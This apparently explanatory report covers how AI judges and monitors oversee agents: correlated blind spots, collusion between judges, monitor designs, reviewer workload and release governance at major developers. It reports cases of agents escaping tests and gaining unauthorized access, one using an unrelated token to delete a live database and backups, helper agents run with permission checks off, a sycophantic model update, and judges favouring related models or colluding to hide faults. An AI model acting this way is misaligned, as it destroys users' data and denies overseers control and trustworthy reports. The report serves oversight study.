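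The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own source model is the judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges. For example, the score would be 23.6% if each student had a win rate of about 62% with its own source model as judge and 38% with the other judge. Li and colleagues also tried judges less closely related to the source of the training data.

| How the judge was related to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
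|---|---|
| It was the same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| It was another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| It was an older model from the same developer | 2.8% |

The effect depended on the models and the training data. When Llama 3.3 replaced Gemini, the score was about zero. When the student was trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of other answers, rather than on answers those models had written, the score was 5.2%. When the researchers mixed in data from other sources, leakage fell in proportion, and they found no threshold below which it clearly vanished.

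The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their students, but a small program trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up features of their sources' style, and the judges responded to those features. The second row of the table makes choosing a judge harder, because the student and the judge had no direct contact. A developer would need to know which models wrote the training data and what those models had learned from.

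### How much a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both judges miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the share of faults that two independent judges would both miss, and the second term is the covariance of their misses. The second judge catches (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the faults that the first one misses. The table gives the results for judges that each miss 20% of faults.

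| Correlation ρ | Faults both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.16 | 6.6% | 67% |
| 0.39 | 10.3% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The three middle correlations are the lowest, average and highest between pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If they had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. For this panel ρ is 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

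For judges that miss equally many faults, ρ equals the simple measure of excess agreement described earlier, so the two models in that example would both be wrong on 13.6% of questions. The formula also applies to an author and a judge. When the author gets 20% of tasks wrong and the judge would miss an error on 20%, undetected errors remain in 4% of tasks if their errors are independent and in 13.6% if ρ is 0.6.

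If a flag from either judge counts, independent judges will flag more harmless actions than correlated ones. Suppose each judge also raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, at least one judge flags 6.9% of harmless actions. If their false alarms are independent, this rises to 9.75%, which gives reviewers more work.

### Shared blind spots and collusion

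Two judges can have highly correlated misses without cooperating. They may have learned the same false fact or the same bad coding habit, and each would miss the fault even if the other did not exist. Collusion requires coordination. Colluding judges might appear independent on every routine test and hide only the few faults that mattered, so a low measured ρ does not protect against collusion. The judges could then miss more than 20% of those faults, because they would be hiding ones they had found.

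A developer can check for favouritism by planting the same fault in work by models related to the judge and in work by a person or an unrelated model. A judge that cannot detect the fault will miss it in both. If the judge misses it only in a related model's work, authorship is affecting the verdict, though not necessarily on purpose. Khullar and colleagues found leniency in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, so they warn that leniency may not be strong evidence of scheming and can occur even when scheming has been ruled out. Researchers have also raised the possibility that more capable models would deliberately protect one another.

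Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could readily prevent collusion even among question-answering systems far more capable than people. Collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, circumstances and roles. To deceive a person who asks several of them the same question, they must all settle on the same lie, and one dissenting answer can expose it. The developer decides how to train each system, what it sees, whether it remembers earlier exchanges, and whether it gains by exposing another's error. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts this argument and looks for conditions in which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

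If each system has a 10% chance of reporting a plot and they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 81% with two systems and 12% with twenty. Twenty copies of one model in the same situation might all decide the same way, and the chance that none reports it would then be 90%.

Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it, perhaps one that no person had thought of. Defenders answer that general claims about intelligent systems don't justify rejecting a promising method without something close to a proof. The critics think that is too much to ask, and add that even if one system did betray the others, people would still have to make use of the betrayal. An intermediate view is that Drexler's approach could work for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but that two systems with few constraints, such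 as two models debating each other, would become more likely to collude as they grew more capable.

The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can get each system to decide independently whether to stay silent. The evidence on shared mistakes casts doubt on one of Drexler's conditions, because models from different developers differ less in what they know than one might expect. Developers can still vary the systems' information, memory and roles, and can reward a judge for exposing errors, much as economists who model collusion recommend for human supervisors. But a common arrangement today is one agent and one monitor, and people who hold the intermediate view expect the approach to fail in a group that small.

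### What each option costs in accuracy

The cheapest improvement is to have the judge work in a fresh conversation, which made judges more accurate in Khullar and colleagues' coding test. This costs more than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, because the judge has to read the material again, while a follow-up can reuse earlier computation. Letting the judge reason for longer in the original conversation did not consistently help.

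Removing authorship labels takes almost no effort and prevents the shift of about 0.4 points that Chae and colleagues measured. Hiding the author's style is harder. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers to remove their style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, however, paraphrasing did not reduce the judge's bias. Rewriting can also remove evidence, since a monitor may need the exact wording of a command to detect that it is dangerous.

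A model from a different developer avoids most of the family effect but may share many of the same blind spots. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared language models with typed decision models, another kind of judge, and found that both tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. The benefit of an outside model also depends on the kind of error. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's answers to questions containing misleading cues. A reviewer from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the cue was a false appeal to authority. GPT-4o did better than the same-family reviewer on three of the four kinds of cue, but no single outside reviewer was best on all four.

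If the outside model is weaker than the developer's own, its judgments will be less accurate. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how well models answered questions and how well they judged other models' answers. The developer must also either send its model's work to a competitor or use a model whose weights it can download and run itself.

The same loss applies to a weaker model that the developer chooses because the model is better understood, for example from years of records of its mistakes. Used alone, such a model may miss too much, and it will mark down correct answers that are too advanced for it, but it can be a good second judge. Suppose the main judge and a possible second judge each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.6. Together they leave 13.6% undetected. Replacing the second judge with a weaker one that misses 35%, with a correlation of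 0.1, leaves only 8.9%. (For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the undetected share is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).) In this example, the weaker judge is the better addition if its correlation with the main judge is below about 0.35.

Goel and colleagues found a similar advantage in training. They used small models, each already trained for a task, to label data for larger models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained more where the small model made different mistakes from theirs.

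Human spot-checkers share no weights with the model, but they often disagree with each other too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers and excluded one of them under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of pairs, so one person's opinion can't settle whether a judge was wrong in a particular case. Human verdicts are more useful in large numbers, for correcting a known bias. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly favoured GPT-4's students than their rivals. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of human verdicts reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3, the largest improvement of any method they tried.

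Random spot checks are also poor at finding rare faults. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the judge misses 20 of them, a person who checks 200 of the actions it passed has about a one in three chance of seeing any of those 20. Planting known faults is more efficient. If two judges each miss 20% of 200 planted faults, they will both miss about eight if their errors are independent and about 27 if the correlation is 0.6, a difference large enough to notice. Some of the planted faults should come from the judged model, since faults written by people or other models may not reveal the blind spots that the judged model shares with the judge.

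## Deciding who acts when a monitor raises a flag

After choosing a monitor for a running AI agent, a developer has to decide what happens when the monitor raises a flag. The monitor can block the action, pause it until a flag reviewer decides, or log it and let the agent continue until somebody reads the log. With blocking, the monitor both assesses the action and decides what to do about it, while pausing and logging leave at least part of the decision to a person.

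### Blocking, pausing and logging

| Arrangement | Who can stop the action | How long it takes | Errors that go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The monitor | Seconds at most | Harmful actions the monitor allows, and harmless ones it blocks if the agent simply tries another way |
| Pause | The monitor stops it, and a flag reviewer decides whether it goes ahead | Seconds to stop, then minutes or hours to decide | Harmful actions the monitor allows or the reviewer approves |
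| Log | Nobody, though a reviewer can stop what the agent does next | Half an hour to several months | Anything the developer did not record or did not read |

With a complete log, a developer can search for actions the monitor missed, but this can be slow. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had left out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the company ran a two-stage sweep of 481 million transcripts and sent 9.2 million for closer review.

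A developer can block and log at the same time, but a single fault should not be able to disable both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous biology questions and from recording what they would have blocked. The fault lasted eleven months and left no filter records to review for that period. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it scanned them afterwards and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

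### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces nine true flags and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. If the developer has eight reviewers, who can work 64 hours a day between them, the backlog grows by 20 hours a day. After ten days, a new flag waits about three days for a reviewer.

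A second automated stage can recheck the flags before a person sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) that checks the commands of the company's coding agent. Its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks what the first blocked, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the true ones. The table applies those proportions to the example and compares the result with reading a random tenth of the flags.

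| What people review | Flags a day | Hours a day | Harmful actions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,009 | 84 | 9 |
| Flags that pass a second automated stage | 55 | 4.6 | 8 |
| A random tenth of the flags | 101 | 8.4 | 0.9 |

The second stage saves nearly 80 hours of work a day and misses one extra action, which seems worthwhile. Reviewers never see the true flags it discards, so the developer needs to reread some of its rejections to learn what it is missing. The miss rate is also uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

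Random sampling finds far fewer harmful actions, but it gives an unbiased sample of the flags. Over a month, reviewers would read about 27 true flags, enough to learn what kinds of harm are common. This helps them find faults that an agent repeats every day, but it is nearly useless for catching a one-time action such as deleting a database. AI control researchers, who design safeguards for agents that might be working against their developers, generally treat human review as scarce and concentrate it on the most suspicious actions.

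### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI at first relied on logging. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, one of its most capable models reviewed about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, about 30 minutes later. That figure left out other kinds of work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

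OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a new system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

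This rule is a good defence against motivated reasoning because a research team that wants its experiment to continue has to prove that the alert is false, and if nobody is sure, the activity stops. But an agent could still run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

Anthropic has instead sampled much of its internal traffic, at rates listed in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report. One monitor read all the extended reasoning from common agent setups. Another, which also saw the prompts, read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. After further filtering, people read about 50 cases a week. In the workload example, a monitor that read 0.2%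 of actions would see a harmful one about once every 50 days.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents and had built a classifier for its testing environments. If a model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a person. It also alerts a person, who takes over once the agent has stopped.

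### Replacing permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In effect, it flagged every such action for the user to review. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and they approved about 93%. Anthropic reduced the number of requests by 84% by running the agent in a sandbox, where it could change only files in its workspace and had no network access by default. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which the two-stage classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

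The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its plan. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

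In newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. To test for inattention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

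| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% |

Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer working on a live system might read more carefully. But the difference is so large that these factors probably affect its size more than its direction.

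In the same data, tired reviewers added little to an accurate classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the classifier's misses if they had caught them as often as they caught the other dangerous commands. People and the classifier therefore seem to share some blind spots, as pairs of AI judges do.

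Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Auto mode combines two roles that permission requests kept separate, and it seems to work better. With permission requests, the person deciding wanted the task finished, like the loan officers at Berg's bank, whereas the classifier has no stake in finishing it. People keep some authority because they can set rules in advance about which services to trust and which actions to block. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

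### When the monitor should act alone

A monitor has to act on its own when an agent can cause damage before a person could respond. If the developer can easily undo the agent's action, logging is usually enough.

Who should act also depends on how easily the developer can undo the stop. Pausing one command usually delays work by only a few minutes, so the monitor can do it on weak evidence, and a person can then decide whether to resume. Stopping a company's entire research programme is much more disruptive, so a person should normally make that decision.

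The workload example gives a rough test for automatic blocking. The monitor raises about 111 false flags for every true one, so blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 111 times as much damage as a wrong block. With the second stage, the ratio falls to about six. After a wrong block in Claude Code, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, so blocking commands that could destroy a company's data easily passes this test.

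eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* describes such a case. A coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work for PocketOS, whose software rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

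An alert 30 minutes later would have been useful only for starting the recovery. A monitor that could block actions could have intervened either when the agent used a token nobody had given it or when it sent the delete command. A pause might also have worked if the user had read the request. The case supports letting the monitor stop the action, but a developer shouldn't depend on that alone, because the classifier has a 17% miss rate. PocketOS could also have made the deletion reversible by keeping backups where the agent's token could not reach them.

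Anthropic has had both a failure and a success of this kind. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. Anthropic also reports that, in another case, auto mode stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about two thousand containers (isolated units of running software) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

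If any flag could trigger a shutdown of the whole fleet of agents, there would be about 1,000 false shutdowns a day in the workload example, or 47 with the second stage. Deciding to shut down a fleet also takes more interpretation of the evidence, because somebody has to judge whether one agent's behaviour is a sign of a wider problem.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its leading models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Pausing agents based on what they could do made sense while it was unclear how many others might behave the same way. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. Some were still paused in mid-August. The company says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

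Leaving this decision to people probably added little to the harm. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cites public reports that about a week passed between the agents' escape and OpenAI tracing the activity to its own tests. A full day of deliberation would have been short by comparison. A monitor that could stop individual agents immediately would have helped more than one that could shut down the fleet.

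A developer can also shorten the debate by deciding in advance what would justify a pause. OpenAI separately paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, and the company had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed that level of risk in cybersecurity.

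### Signs that flag review has become a formality

In the workload example, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 flags without reading them would be correct about 99% of the time, so a developer can't judge reviewers by accuracy or how many flags they dismiss. It has to plant some flags with known answers, as Anthropic did with its testers. Twenty are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of real problems from one who catches half. With a pass mark of 15, the good reviewer would fail about 1% of the time and the poor one would pass about 2% of the time. Some planted flags should come late in a shift, when attention is likely to be lowest.

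The time spent on each flag is easier to measure. If a team clears 1,009 flags in ten working hours, it has spent about 36 seconds on each. The developer should also check whether reviewers finish before the action becomes final. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a monitor that reads an agent's work after the session may produce its risk score only after the code has become part of the product. They suggest that auditors track the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

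Dismissed flags need checking too. Anthropic found that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A second person who reread a random sample of dismissed flags each week could find such mistakes sooner. Automated filters can also discard real problems before a person sees them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and that it sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real problems they then miss.

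Another warning sign is that people start avoiding the review. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Reviewers may lack the authority to act on what they find. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to meet a formal requirement and are not designed to follow that person's judgment. A developer can ask its reviewers when they last stopped an agent and what happened afterwards. If none has ever stopped one, the developer should run a drill to find out whether they can.

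It should also be clear who gives the order. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents named someone who could allow temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but nobody who could pause or restrict a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated team and an overseeing board to supervise a company's internal use of its models. A board would be too slow to stop a single runaway agent, so each shift also needs one named person who can do so without asking anyone else.

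## From red-team findings to a release decision

One person with the right authority can stop a runaway agent, but testers who find a problem in an unreleased model are usually several steps away from anyone who can stop the release. At each step, somebody summarises or reinterprets what they found.

### The path of one finding at OpenAI

Suppose a member of OpenAI's red team gets a new model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, although its safeguards should prevent this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews the report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A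 board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The red-teamer starts with a full transcript of the model's answer, but the chief executive may see only a sentence about it in a recommendation. If each of the three handovers has a one in ten chance of omitting the finding, the chief executive will miss it 27% of the time. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so the red-teamer could check what became of the finding. However, the framework sets no deadline for supplying the summary, so it might arrive after the release.

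The advisory group can't delay a release by withholding its recommendation, because the framework lets the company's leadership decide without it. If the group needs another week for tests, it has to persuade the person it advises to wait. That person also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so members who want to be reappointed have a reason not to oppose too many launches.

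### Who does what at three companies

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. A dagger (†) marks two roles that the same executive holds.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
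|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Staff and outside testers |
| Interprets the results | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts draft a risk report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether it is adequate † | Staff, in a safety case |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, though other staff comment on the draft | Unclear |
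| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer † | An "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Role of the board | Can review and reverse the decision | Usually learns of the decision afterwards | Unclear |
| Appeal to the board | No formal right for the advisory group | Staff can report breaches of the policy, which the board hears about every quarter | Unclear |

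At Anthropic, the two people who decide whether the evidence is good enough also decide what to do about it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and receives complaints that the company has broken it, duties that other companies might divide. Staff can complain instead to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a board member.

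This combined role avoids a handover, but it makes an override harder to detect. At OpenAI, somebody could later compare the advisory group's recommendation with the chief executive's decision. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to that recommendation is the staff's comments on the draft report. These comments go with the finished report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission.

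Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so it can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. The policy requires staff comments and notice to the board only for full reports, so a release between reports may get less scrutiny inside the company.

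Google's procedure is harder for outsiders to follow. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a governance body must approve a safety case before Google makes a model with critical capabilities generally available. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for Google's public policy and government relations unit. This separates them from the people who build the models. But their new managers have to defend the company to regulators, and so have their own reason to prefer reassuring findings.

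Google's process can at least lead to a restricted release. On 30 September 2026, the company withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

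The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and let a small share of users try the new version. Both gave good results. Expert testers also talked with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured it.

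OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Most users therefore had some form of the update for about four days.

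OpenAI did separate assessment from decision, since testers reported a concern and somebody else overrode it. But the user trial was a poor reason to override them, because training had rewarded answers that users liked and the trial then measured whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both. The automated tests could not correct for this because they measured other things.

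The testers also had no formal way to block the update. OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* ten days earlier, but the framework's tracked risks were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so the Safety Advisory Group did not have to consider an unpleasant change in personality.

OpenAI's account does not show whether motivated reasoning affected the decision. A vague complaint is weak evidence of harm. Suppose one update in twenty is harmful, and testers have vague doubts about 60% of harmful updates and 30% of harmless ones. An update they doubted would then have only about a 10% chance of being harmful, up from 5%. That might not justify cancelling the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what bothered the testers. OpenAI described its choice as whether to launch or hold back, but it could also have written a test for the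 suspected problem before deciding.

OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. These measures give testers' impressions a formal place in the decision. But OpenAI did not name anyone who could block a launch over its leaders' objections.

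### Auditors who report to the board

A company could check whether it keeps such promises by setting up an internal audit function, as banks and listed companies already do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes a programme of audits, and the board approves it. The auditors examine whether the company's tests, safeguards and decision procedures work as intended, and report their findings directly to the board. They don't recommend whether to release a particular model.

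The auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to give the most direct evidence of danger, but to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper, and their findings stay valid longer because procedures change less often than models. They are also the most useful for checking whether red-team findings reach the person who can act on them.

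An auditor could do this by sampling last year's alarms and following each one to the final decision. If four out of 40 alarms never reached the decider, following ten at random would give a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and following twenty would give a 95% chance. Before the GPT-4o update, an auditor could also have asked how an expert tester's objection would stop a launch, and learned that the launch might go ahead anyway.

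The company can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. In-house auditors know the company's systems and can work without exposing its secrets to outsiders, but they may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

In a 2024 paper, Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at AI companies, warned that auditors' independence could be difficult to preserve in organisations led by their founders. If the founder dominates the board, reporting to the board provides little protection. Audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company with annual audits might make three releases before anyone found a fault in its procedure, and the audit would mainly protect later ones. More frequent audits of a few steps, such as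 how the company records objections, would reveal faults sooner without requiring an audit before every launch.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they manage severe risks properly, but it does not specify who does the checking. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were right.

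### Thresholds that developers can move

Auditors can tell a board whether executives followed the company's rules, but this is less useful if the executives can change any rule that becomes inconvenient. Thresholds set in advance can restrain decision-makers, as they did when OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's framework requires such a pause to last until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

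The effect of a threshold depends partly on who decides whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI sets certain test scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This flexibility can make the company more cautious, and OpenAI says it has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. But it also gives a decision-maker who wants to launch more room to explain away a high score.

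Anthropic has had difficulty with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as a precaution.

Two weeks later, the company rewrote the policy. The old threshold concerned AI that could fully automate entry-level research. The current one is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. This is a much higher bar, although the policy now covers sabotage by AI systems under a separate threshold. Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated research four times since it introduced the first in October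 2024.

A small change in wording can matter when a model is close to a threshold. The policy defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one year. In its example, a ninefold yearly gain in effective scale, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would become an 81-fold gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. In the policy's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain. No current measure of AI progress is likely to distinguish reliably between a 76-fold and an 81-fold gain.

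METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the threshold to exclude cases where AI tools only kept progress from slowing. It said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had been hard to define. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the definition when it was close to meeting it.

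On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for closer monitoring of the company's AI development, ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. The company promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched their precautions. It says it would strongly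 consider a pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI has made a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it determines that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

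The argument from competition is tempting to a decider who wants to launch, because there is nearly always a rival. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report in advance if this argument plays a major part in the case for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company can also use the reports to signal, even if it proceeds, that it considers the industry's risks unacceptably high. Requiring approval is the stronger protection, since a warning does not stop a release. But somebody has to judge whether the argument plays a "major" part, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps decide on releases, also interprets the policy.

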